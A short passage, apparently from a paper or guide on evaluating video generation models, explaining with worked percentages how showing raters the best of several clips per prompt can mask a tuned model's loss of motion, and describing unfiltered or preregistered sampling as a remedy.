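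Picking clips by hand can hide a loss of motion. Suppose the base model completes a cartwheel in 50% of its clips and the tuned model in 20%. If the team generates five clips per prompt and shows the best, raters see a complete cartwheel from the base model for 97% of prompts and from the tuned model for 67%. With 20 clips per prompt, the figures are almost 100% and 99%, so the difference nearly disappears even though the team treated both models alike.

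Zhang and colleagues did not filter their generated clips, and *DOLLAR* drew the clips for its human study at random. A team can go further by writing down the prompts and random seeds before generating anything, then showing raters every resulting clip, including failures.
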